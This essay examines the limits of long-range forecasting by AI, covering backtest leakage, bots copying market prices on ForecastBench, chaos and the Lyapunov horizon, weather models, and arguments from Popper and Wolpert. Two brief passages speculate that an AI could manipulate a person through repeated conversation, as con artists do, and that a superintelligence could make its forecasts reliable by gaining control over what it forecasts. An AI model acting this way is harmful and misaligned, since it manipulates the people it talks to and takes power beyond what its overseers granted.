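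*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ordinary models only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Its system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. De Neufville thinks that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis.

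Some easy improvements also remain. Some bots still can't read certain web pages. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* found that a standard statistical correction for probabilities that are routinely too extreme or too cautious improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. So the premise that forecasting improves with AI capability looks sound over a range of months, if "capability" includes the whole system and not just the model.

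### Leaked answers and copied prices

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often run backtests, which ask a model to forecast events that have already happened. The answers can leak into these tests. *LEAF* (2026) reports severely inflated scores on events from before models' training cut-offs, which the models may remember. Search engines also return articles with the wrong date, or later articles that mention the outcome. Specialists found that 8.6% of the events collected by *LEAF*'s search revealed later information. An automated fact-checking step reduced that to 1.6%.

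Even the choice of questions can leak an answer, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks a model to imagine it is 2024 and predict whether a volcano will erupt before 2030. If the tester already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody can be sure of a "no" until 2030. Questions written from old news stories have a similar bias, since newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen.

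ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid these leaks by using questions about future events. ForecastBench has a different problem. Forecasters see a market price with each market question, and that price is itself a good forecast. In one earlier round, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only repeated the market price would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. A few entries would look better than the price by luck, and after allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better.

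Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beats the price if tested alone, which is fair because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. They had also seen the same prices as everyone else, so Cassi's result is some evidence that an AI system can add information of its own. The margins are small, partly because about half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room to improve on them.

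*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, reports more pessimistic results. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models added no more. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much. This is hard to reconcile with a general rise in forecasting skill, though it applies more to the models themselves than to elaborate systems like Cassi's.

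The *Financial Times* found something similar when it backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and it cited market-based trackers in its explanations. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, though one success could easily be luck.

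Whether an AI copied its forecast from a market may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate number for next month. It matters a great deal for a question about 2076, which is unlikely to have an active market to copy.

### Predicting which research will work

Many long-range forecasts depend on which lines of research succeed, and AI systems have a mixed record of predicting this. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would perform better on standard tests. The experiments had already been done, but the papers appeared after the model's training cut-off. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on about 6,000 such pairs, plus a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for human experts.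 OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model without the extra training, did no better than chance, so the training seems to have mattered more than general ability.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would do as well as Fable 5 roughly one time in 25. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

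Some of the proposals the experts rejected might have worked, so a model that agrees with the experts may still be wrong. But *TASTE* gives no sign that models automatically get better at judging proposals as they become more capable.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human work. Experts who did not know which ideas were the AI's rated them nearly as well presented as the human ones, but much less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably poor ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

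People have also been poor at forecasting AI research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Alexander gives another example of underestimation. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year. One low forecast may be bad luck, but a long series of errors in the same direction is more worrying, especially for anyone trying to forecast an intelligence explosion.

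### From months to decades

All these scores come from short-range questions. The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions about later dates, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

There is a little evidence on how well people forecast over longer periods. Superforecasters earned that name mainly on questions lasting less than a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over three years, based on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

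*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined much longer-range predictions, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, which made them easier to forecast. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even at short range.

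This finding gives some support to the hope that short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts, because expertise that helped early on was associated with accuracy that lasted longer. But the study covers only two subjects, both chosen because they change slowly. Broader predictions have fared badly. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people in 1892 to describe the world of 1992. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main forms of transport, and none of them foresaw the computer.

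How much a better short-range forecaster helps at long range depends on how quickly a subject becomes unpredictable. As an invented example, suppose one forecaster can account for 60% of the variation in next month's outcomes and a better one can account for 90%. For something like national borders, those shares might halve every 30 years, so 30 years ahead the better forecaster would still account for 45% of the variation and the other for 30%. For something like a politician's popularity, the shares might halve every year. After 30 years both would be below a billionth, and both forecasters would be useless. Each forecaster's score for next month is the same in both cases, so those scores can't show how long the advantage will last. A more intelligent forecaster might also find a theory that slows the decline, and that would not be visible in next month's scores either.

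Governments also need to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Alexander writes that when the Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't rerun history this way, so a good score in the game wouldn't establish that the same skill works on real policies.

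The first direct evidence on longer horizons will come from forecasts that AI systems have already made. ForecastBench's three-year questions from July 2024 can be scored in 2027, and its ten-year questions in 2034. By then the systems that answered them will be long out of date, and developers will have had to build their successors without that feedback.

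## Chaos, imperfect measurement and the limits of computation

Mathematics sets some limits on long-range forecasting, so we can learn about them now. The best-understood limit applies to chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially.

### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose the first measurement of a chaotic system is wrong by a small amount, δ₀. After a time t, the error has grown to roughly

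error = δ₀ × e^(λt)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time to failure:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ δ₀)

Better measurement reduces the initial error δ₀, but the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks. Measuring ten times more precisely adds the same amount of time to the horizon whether the instruments were crude or excellent to begin with. If the tolerable error is 10,000 times the initial error, a forecaster who wants to see twice as far ahead must raise that ratio to 100 million. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* concludes that the horizon depends mostly on λ, which is a property of the system being forecast.

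Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works through the example of a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and a gap L of 5 cm to the next. Suppose the ball is off its expected path by a tiny distance d. It hits the curved disc at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

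L × 2d/R = (2 × 5 ÷ 2) × d = 5d

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and the number of bounces before the forecast fails is at most ln(Δ ÷ δ₀) ÷ ln 5. If the player knows the ball's position to within a micrometre (δ₀) and can tolerate an error of a centimetre (Δ), the ratio is 10,000 and the forecast lasts at most 5.7 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely raises that limit by only 4.3 bounces.

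### The quantum floor

A superintelligence could presumably keep building better instruments, but Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that measurements can only improve so far. They imagine an AI with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity becomes. Some initial error therefore always remains, and chaos amplifies it.

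In the pinball example, Heninger takes the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, as the smallest possible error. After 12 bounces, the error has grown to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc. Nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disc, however hard they think.

How much this matters depends on how fast errors grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares systems by their Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. For chaotic activity in neurons it is typically less than a second. For the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle it is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there is no obstacle to a forecast for the next century. (Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring what is happening inside a fault.)

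Most real cases are also much less clear-cut than pinball. Neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that atomic-scale uncertainty regularly grows large enough to change what a person does, but they acknowledge that nobody knows. Their mathematics sets a limit on how well systems known to be chaotic can be predicted, but it can't establish which parts of human affairs are chaotic.

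### Whether the argument proves too much

Some people go further and argue that chaos leaves a superintelligence little room to outperform humans. They say that plans depend on predictions and much of the world is chaotic, so plans soon fail however clever the planner is. Critics reply that this argument would also rule out things humans have already done in the same chaotic world, such as reaching the Moon and surviving in Antarctica. It would rule out further human progress too, which hardly anyone expects to stop.

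To defend that argument, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that the remaining chaos can't be avoided. Nobody has shown either, and Sotala's point about the birth canal suggests that it would be an odd coincidence if both were true. But Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim, which this reply doesn't refute. They accept that an AI could far outperform people at many tasks, and say only that some predictions have a low limit on their accuracy.

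AI Impacts illustrates the difference with three games. Most people learn as children to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room to improve. Chess has much more room for skill, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. Predicting where a pinball will go after many bounces is impossible for everyone. A superintelligence might find that far more real-world problems resemble chess than pinball, and still be no better than people at the ones that resemble pinball.

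The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that long-range goals are more like pinball. Their evidence, as AI Impacts describes it, is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than Swedish mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. AI Impacts replies that chief executives may also need charisma, and that companies that have to trade intelligence against charisma will end up with less of each. That explanation seems better, and the data cover only the human range of cognitive ability.

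### What stays predictable

A chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when nobody can predict its exact path, much as an insurer can predict the yearly total of road accidents. Heninger and Johnson accept this and expect that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns people have missed.

They also describe two kinds of system in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In one, the system can settle into several different patterns of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start determine which. In the other, the pattern itself keeps changing chaotically. A forecaster who has carefully measured past averages would then have the wrong averages for the future. Simple physical systems often have stable statistics, but it is much less clear that politics or technology do.

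Pinball players can also deal with chaos by avoiding it. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. He considers this consistent with his argument, since the players avoid the parts of the board where the limit on prediction applies. His critics think it defeats the argument, because the aim of pinball is to score points and the experts score plenty. Both are right about their own question, since the score can be very high even though the ball's path can't be predicted far ahead.

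### Control in place of prediction

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would let people manage the weather despite its instability. The physicist Freeman Dyson remembered him telling an audience at Princeton around 1950, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* notes that this is Dyson's recollection, not a direct quotation. But when von Neumann applied for funding for the first computer forecasts, he did list weather modification as a possible result of the research, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

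Control helps because it stops errors from building up. Suppose the pinball has to stay within a centimetre of a planned path for 100 bounces. Without corrections, the error would grow by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰, so the starting position would have to be accurate to about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible. If a machine instead measures the ball every five bounces and returns it to within a micrometre of the path, the error grows by a factor of 5⁵, or 3,125, between corrections and reaches only about 3 millimetres. The machine can repeat this for any number of bounces without more accurate instruments.

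Speed, strength and foresight can partly replace one another, so a controller that acts quickly enough hardly needs to forecast. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapidly vibrating its support can hold both rods upright, even though the motor has no information about where they are. The plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, and control systems keep it in place by reacting faster than the disturbances grow.

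The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) modelled a similar trade-off for people who have to adapt to a changing environment. Short-range forecasts can provide much of the benefit of long-range ones if people can adjust their plans as they go. For example, a farmer who chooses a crop every spring needs a forecast for one season, while a farmer who plants an orchard needs one for thirty years, because moving the trees later would be very expensive. So a superintelligence that could act quickly and cheaply would have less use for fifty-year forecasts than people do.

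### Systems that belong to someone else

In all these examples, a controller can observe the system and keep acting on it. The motor is bolted to the pendulum, and the magnets surround the plasma. Most questions about the distant future concern things that no single person, company or government controls in this way.

Chaos offers only a limited solution to this problem, because a controller can aim a single push only about as far ahead as it can predict. A very small push can eventually have a very large effect, and ThatsMaths describes the idea of nudging the atmosphere in just the right way to prevent or cause a particular weather event. But the horizon formula also limits how well anyone can choose the right nudge. Moving a pinball by 3.2 micrometres changes its position five bounces later by a centimetre. If the player's measurement is also wrong by 3.2 micrometres, the ball might end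 up a centimetre off target anyway, which makes the nudge useless.

Steering a chaotic system for longer requires repeated interventions. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to readjust every day as new uncertainties grew. That requires equipment, permission and continuous access. Neighbouring countries might object to losing their rain and could seed clouds of their own.

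The same distinction applies to influencing people. AI Impacts describes an AI saying something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in disaster. No intelligence could plan that chain, because chaos would make several of its steps unpredictable. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the brain's activity is chaotic. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear. But con artists don't simulate their victims' brains. They talk, watch the reaction and try something else, which is feedback control. An AI in regular contact with someone could do the same, so chaos protects people much better against a single planned remark than against repeated conversation.

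People can also limit the damage, as the city with the flood barrier does. A government that can't steer hurricanes can still stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts. Limiting damage is probably the most useful form of control for problems decades away. It depends more on laws and budgets than on foresight, and a government has to start early.

A superintelligence could also make its forecasts more accurate by gaining control over whatever it was forecasting. If a country asked it about 2076, the answer would then be reliable partly because the AI had the power to make it come true, and granting that power is a much bigger decision than asking for advice.

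### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have the longest experience of forecasting a chaotic system. In 1957 one expert already expected an "effective time barrier" to detailed prediction, according to the American Institute of Physics's history of the subject. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on forecasts, usually credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The estimate came from extrapolating the growth of errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere, where they doubled every five days.

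If errors always doubled every five days, a tenfold improvement in measurement would add almost 17 days to the forecast. The gain is much smaller in later models. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which starting errors a tenth of today's size extended forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days in total.

The simple horizon formula does not account for this because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, describes the formula as too naive for any realistic system. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. A tiny disturbance inside a storm can rearrange the clouds within hours, while an error the size of a continent takes days to double.

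*Predictability in the large* gives a rule for strong turbulence in which the growth rate is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the current size of the error. Write the rate as c/δ². The time an error takes to grow by a small amount dδ is then dδ ÷ (δ × c/δ²), or δ dδ/c. Adding up these times from the initial error to the tolerable one gives

T = (Δ² − δ₀²) ÷ 2c

This formula has no logarithm, and T never exceeds Δ²/2c however small δ₀ becomes. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerable error, the forecast lasts 99% of that maximum. Under this rule, better instruments soon add almost nothing to the length of the forecast, long before they reach the quantum floor. In a real fluid, the growth rate stops rising once errors are small enough, so perfect measurement would still add a little.

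Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this levelling-off in ICON, a conventional physics-based model. They ran groups of five simulations with slightly different starting conditions, and shrank the differences from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. At first, each reduction extended the forecasts at a steady rate. Below about a tenth of today's errors, the gains got smaller, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All the runs started from the same date in June 2021, though the result agrees with earlier work.

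Limited computing power also makes forecasting harder. Halving a weather model's grid spacing in all three dimensions gives it eight times as many points and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work increases about sixteenfold. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and guess that exponentially growing computing power has been keeping up with an exponentially harder problem.

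### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over the next few hours, then repeat that step to look further ahead. They don't solve the equations of physics, yet they now beat the best physics-based models on many measures and need far less computing. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, mention an old estimate that forecasting from data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. Calculations of what a superintelligence can never do could be wrong in the same way.

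Selz and Craig also tested six AI models, and none reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit, which would mean that good enough measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed a limit, but only because of numerical noise, which disappeared in two of the models when the researchers used a different type of processor. An AI model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about whether the two-week limit is real. The flaw has not visibly harmed everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are far larger than those in the experiment.

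Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI weather models' failure to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors may explain their accuracy. They trained AI models on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale disturbances. Models trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the rapid error growth. Models trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate. They had learned the average effect of the small disturbances without tracking each one.

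The researchers found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add an error. But together the results suggest that a forecaster can sometimes do better with less detail. An AI that tried to simulate the world atom by atom might forecast worse than one that had learned which details to leave out.

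Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. In 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, skill lasted 27.5 days by the usual standard and remained statistically detectable for 33 days.

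The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that large weather patterns may depend mainly on large-scale errors and only weakly on small disturbances. If so, the atmosphere is more predictable than most meteorologists believe.

However, they found the right starting conditions by using the outcome, which a real forecaster doesn't have. They give no method for finding such conditions in advance. Applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%, so almost all the benefit came from corrections specific to each day.

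Some of those corrections probably compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the test may understate how much of the improvement came from more accurate starting conditions. The experiment makes it less likely that two weeks is a fixed limit on weather forecasting, but nobody has yet used the method to forecast the weather a month ahead.

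### Limits from physics, computing and logic

Chaos is only one restriction on what a superintelligence could know or do. Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms or economies take as long as they take, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them |
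| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision |
| Complexity | Some problems may need more computation than any practical computer can provide |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running |

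These limits apply even to an ideal forecaster. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of the observations and gives simpler ones more weight. No method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds. No computer can run it exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. The ideal method would still depend on measurements, so if no instrument could locate the pinball precisely enough, it could give only probabilities for where the ball would be after 20 bounces.

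Most of the limits are hard to turn into predictions about a particular ability. The complexity limits often describe the worst case, for example, and a quick approximate answer may be good enough in practice. A delivery company can save a lot of fuel without finding the shortest possible route. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Restoring the climate would mean changing long-run averages, which may be possible without forecasting the weather on any particular day.

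## Future discoveries, and agents who react to predictions

Even perfect instruments and unlimited computing power might not be enough to forecast human history, because history depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet and on people who can change what they do after hearing a forecast.

### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument about discoveries in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws or patterns in history and use them to foretell where it is heading. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument. Its central steps are:

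1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also wrote a formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982, and credited its method to Alan Turing. Popper's summary of the proof, quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

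The first step is hard to dispute, but knowledge influences some things much more than others. The average age of a country's population in twenty years depends little on new discoveries, while its main source of electricity may depend on them a great deal. Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects them.

The second step is true of a discovery's full content, as MacIntyre's example of the wheel shows. But people can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do, without being able to make it. Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several elements before chemists found them. An energy analyst can predict that much cheaper batteries would increase sales of electric cars without knowing what the batteries will contain.

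The third step needs the strong version of the second. If people can predict some features of future knowledge, they may be able to predict some of its effects on history. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought unconditional long-range predictions worked only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. Human society is not such a system, but the solar system is, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses.

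### Whether a superintelligence escapes the argument

Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own future results, so it does not rule out one predictor foreseeing what another will discover. A physicist in 1900 who somehow knew all the physics of 1950 could predict that others would discover nuclear fission and that it would make a powerful bomb possible, but she might not know which country would build one first. A superintelligence that had worked out what human scientists would learn by 2060 would be in a similar position.

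This advantage would shrink as the AI took over research. The most important discoveries would then be its own, and it could not write down its future ideas in advance any more than people can. It could still predict some things about them. For example, an AI that searches every possible answer to a problem may know that the search will end on Thursday without knowing what it will find.

A more capable AI might be able to predict the discoveries of a less capable one, but nothing more capable would exist to predict the discoveries of the most capable AI. During an intelligence explosion, each generation would soon have a successor with better ideas. I. J. Good asked how he could guess the principles that ultraintelligent machines would devise, and those machines would face the same question about their successors.

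### Putting a probability on a discovery

Masrani's essays began a long dispute about whether we can still use probabilities where exact prediction fails. They criticised strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. *A case against strong longtermism* argued that there are infinitely many possible futures, since somebody might shout any whole number tomorrow, and that the average outcome across all of them is therefore undefined.

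Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this would also prevent him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party. He could make that estimate because he needed only the number of guests, not every other detail of the evening. Similarly, a forecaster can ask whether anyone will prove a theorem by 2040 without listing every possible proof.

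Daniel also thought that Popper's conclusion might hold for some technical meaning of "predict" but not for the everyday meaning that matters for decisions. He considered AI forecasts harder than climate forecasts but not different in kind. Masrani disagreed, arguing that climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts rely on trends, which can stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not keep growing a foot every year.

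The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate the two subjects as neatly as Masrani suggests. Physical laws help predict how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. But emissions between now and 2100 depend on politics and inventions, so a climate forecast for that year also needs assumptions about human behaviour.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case for people who want to put probabilities on discoveries. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On 19 September 1994 he was close to giving up on repairing it and wanted only to understand why his method had failed. Then he saw how to fix it. Probably nobody alive knew more about the problem, yet he could not tell that he was moments from the answer. On one view, a probability for such a discovery only measures how hopeful somebody feels, because nobody can know how much remains to be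 solved.

The other side has several good replies. Wiles was deciding whether to carry on, not trying to give an accurate probability. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster. And hardly anyone treats all probabilities for discoveries as equally arbitrary. Most people offered odds of 100 to 1 either for or against a commercial fusion power station by 2030 would clearly prefer one side of the bet.

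Progress on a group of problems is easier to forecast than progress on one. Suppose mathematicians have a list of 100 open problems, each with an independent 2% chance of being solved in any year. The chance that a given problem is solved within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A forecaster should therefore expect about 18 solutions, give or take four, without needing to know which problems will be solved or how.

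But this forecast assumes that the 2% rate will continue, and Masrani's warning about trends is a strong objection to that assumption. An intelligence explosion would greatly change the rate of discovery, so past rates would be a poor guide to the period people most want to forecast. I therefore expect probabilities for discoveries to remain meaningful, but to become much less reliable just before and during an explosion.

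### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Popper's argument is about knowledge, but a related limit doesn't depend on discoveries. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it was predicting, even if that universe were deterministic.

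Wolpert uses the term "inference device" for anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a computer or a scientist using one. Let u stand for a complete history of the universe. The device is part of that history, so u fixes both its setup, X(u), and its answer, Y(u). It also fixes any fact about the world, Γ(u), such as whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. The device can infer Γ if, for each value Γ might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have this value?"

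For every device, there is at least one fact that it cannot infer. For example, no device can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong, because the correct answer was yes.

Wolpert can ask the same thing in purely physical terms, so it is not just a trick with words. Suppose the device will display its answer at 11 o'clock. Each possible state of the universe in which the display reads "yes" at that time would, under the laws of physics, become some other state by noon. The device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states. It cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly, even with unlimited computing power and even if its program contains the right answer.

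For any one fact, a device that can infer it is possible in principle, and Wolpert notes that the limits his theorem sets often don't matter in practice. A question about the sea level in 2076 is not normally about the forecaster's own answer. The theorem also can't show that an AI will fail to foresee a particular discovery of its own.

The problem matters more when two forecasters try to predict each other. In an example from Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Bob is asked, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and Alice is asked, "Is Bob's answer no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. More generally, if two devices can be set up independently, they can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly.

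The result is weaker if the devices are allowed some error. Wolpert shows that both can be almost perfectly accurate if the awkward combinations of questions are rare enough. But if each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, both could score 1/2 by always getting one of two questions right and guessing the other, which would make each right 75% of the time.

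### Holmes and Moriarty

Bob wants the answers to match and Alice wants them to differ, just as a hunter wants to be where his prey is and the prey wants to be somewhere else. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty follows in a faster one. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

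Holmes could go on to Dover. But Moriarty would expect that, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty would expect that too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. More intelligence lets each man take this reasoning further, but it never ends.

John von Neumann and Morgenstern found a solution in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave each outcome a value for Moriarty, and assumed that whatever he gains Holmes loses:

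| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes. He loses 50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes to the Continent. If Holmes is alone at Canterbury, the result is a draw, because Holmes is still in England.

Each man should choose at random, using probabilities the other cannot exploit. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. His average result is 100p − 50(1 − p) if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − p) if Holmes stops at Canterbury. These are equal when p = 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. The same calculation for Holmes gives a 40% chance of Dover and a 60% chance of Canterbury. They end up at the same station 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

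An outside forecaster who understood the game perfectly could only give Holmes a 60% chance of stopping at Canterbury. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A less clever Holmes might be easier to predict. If he stopped there 80% of the time out of habit, the expected score would improve to 0.16.

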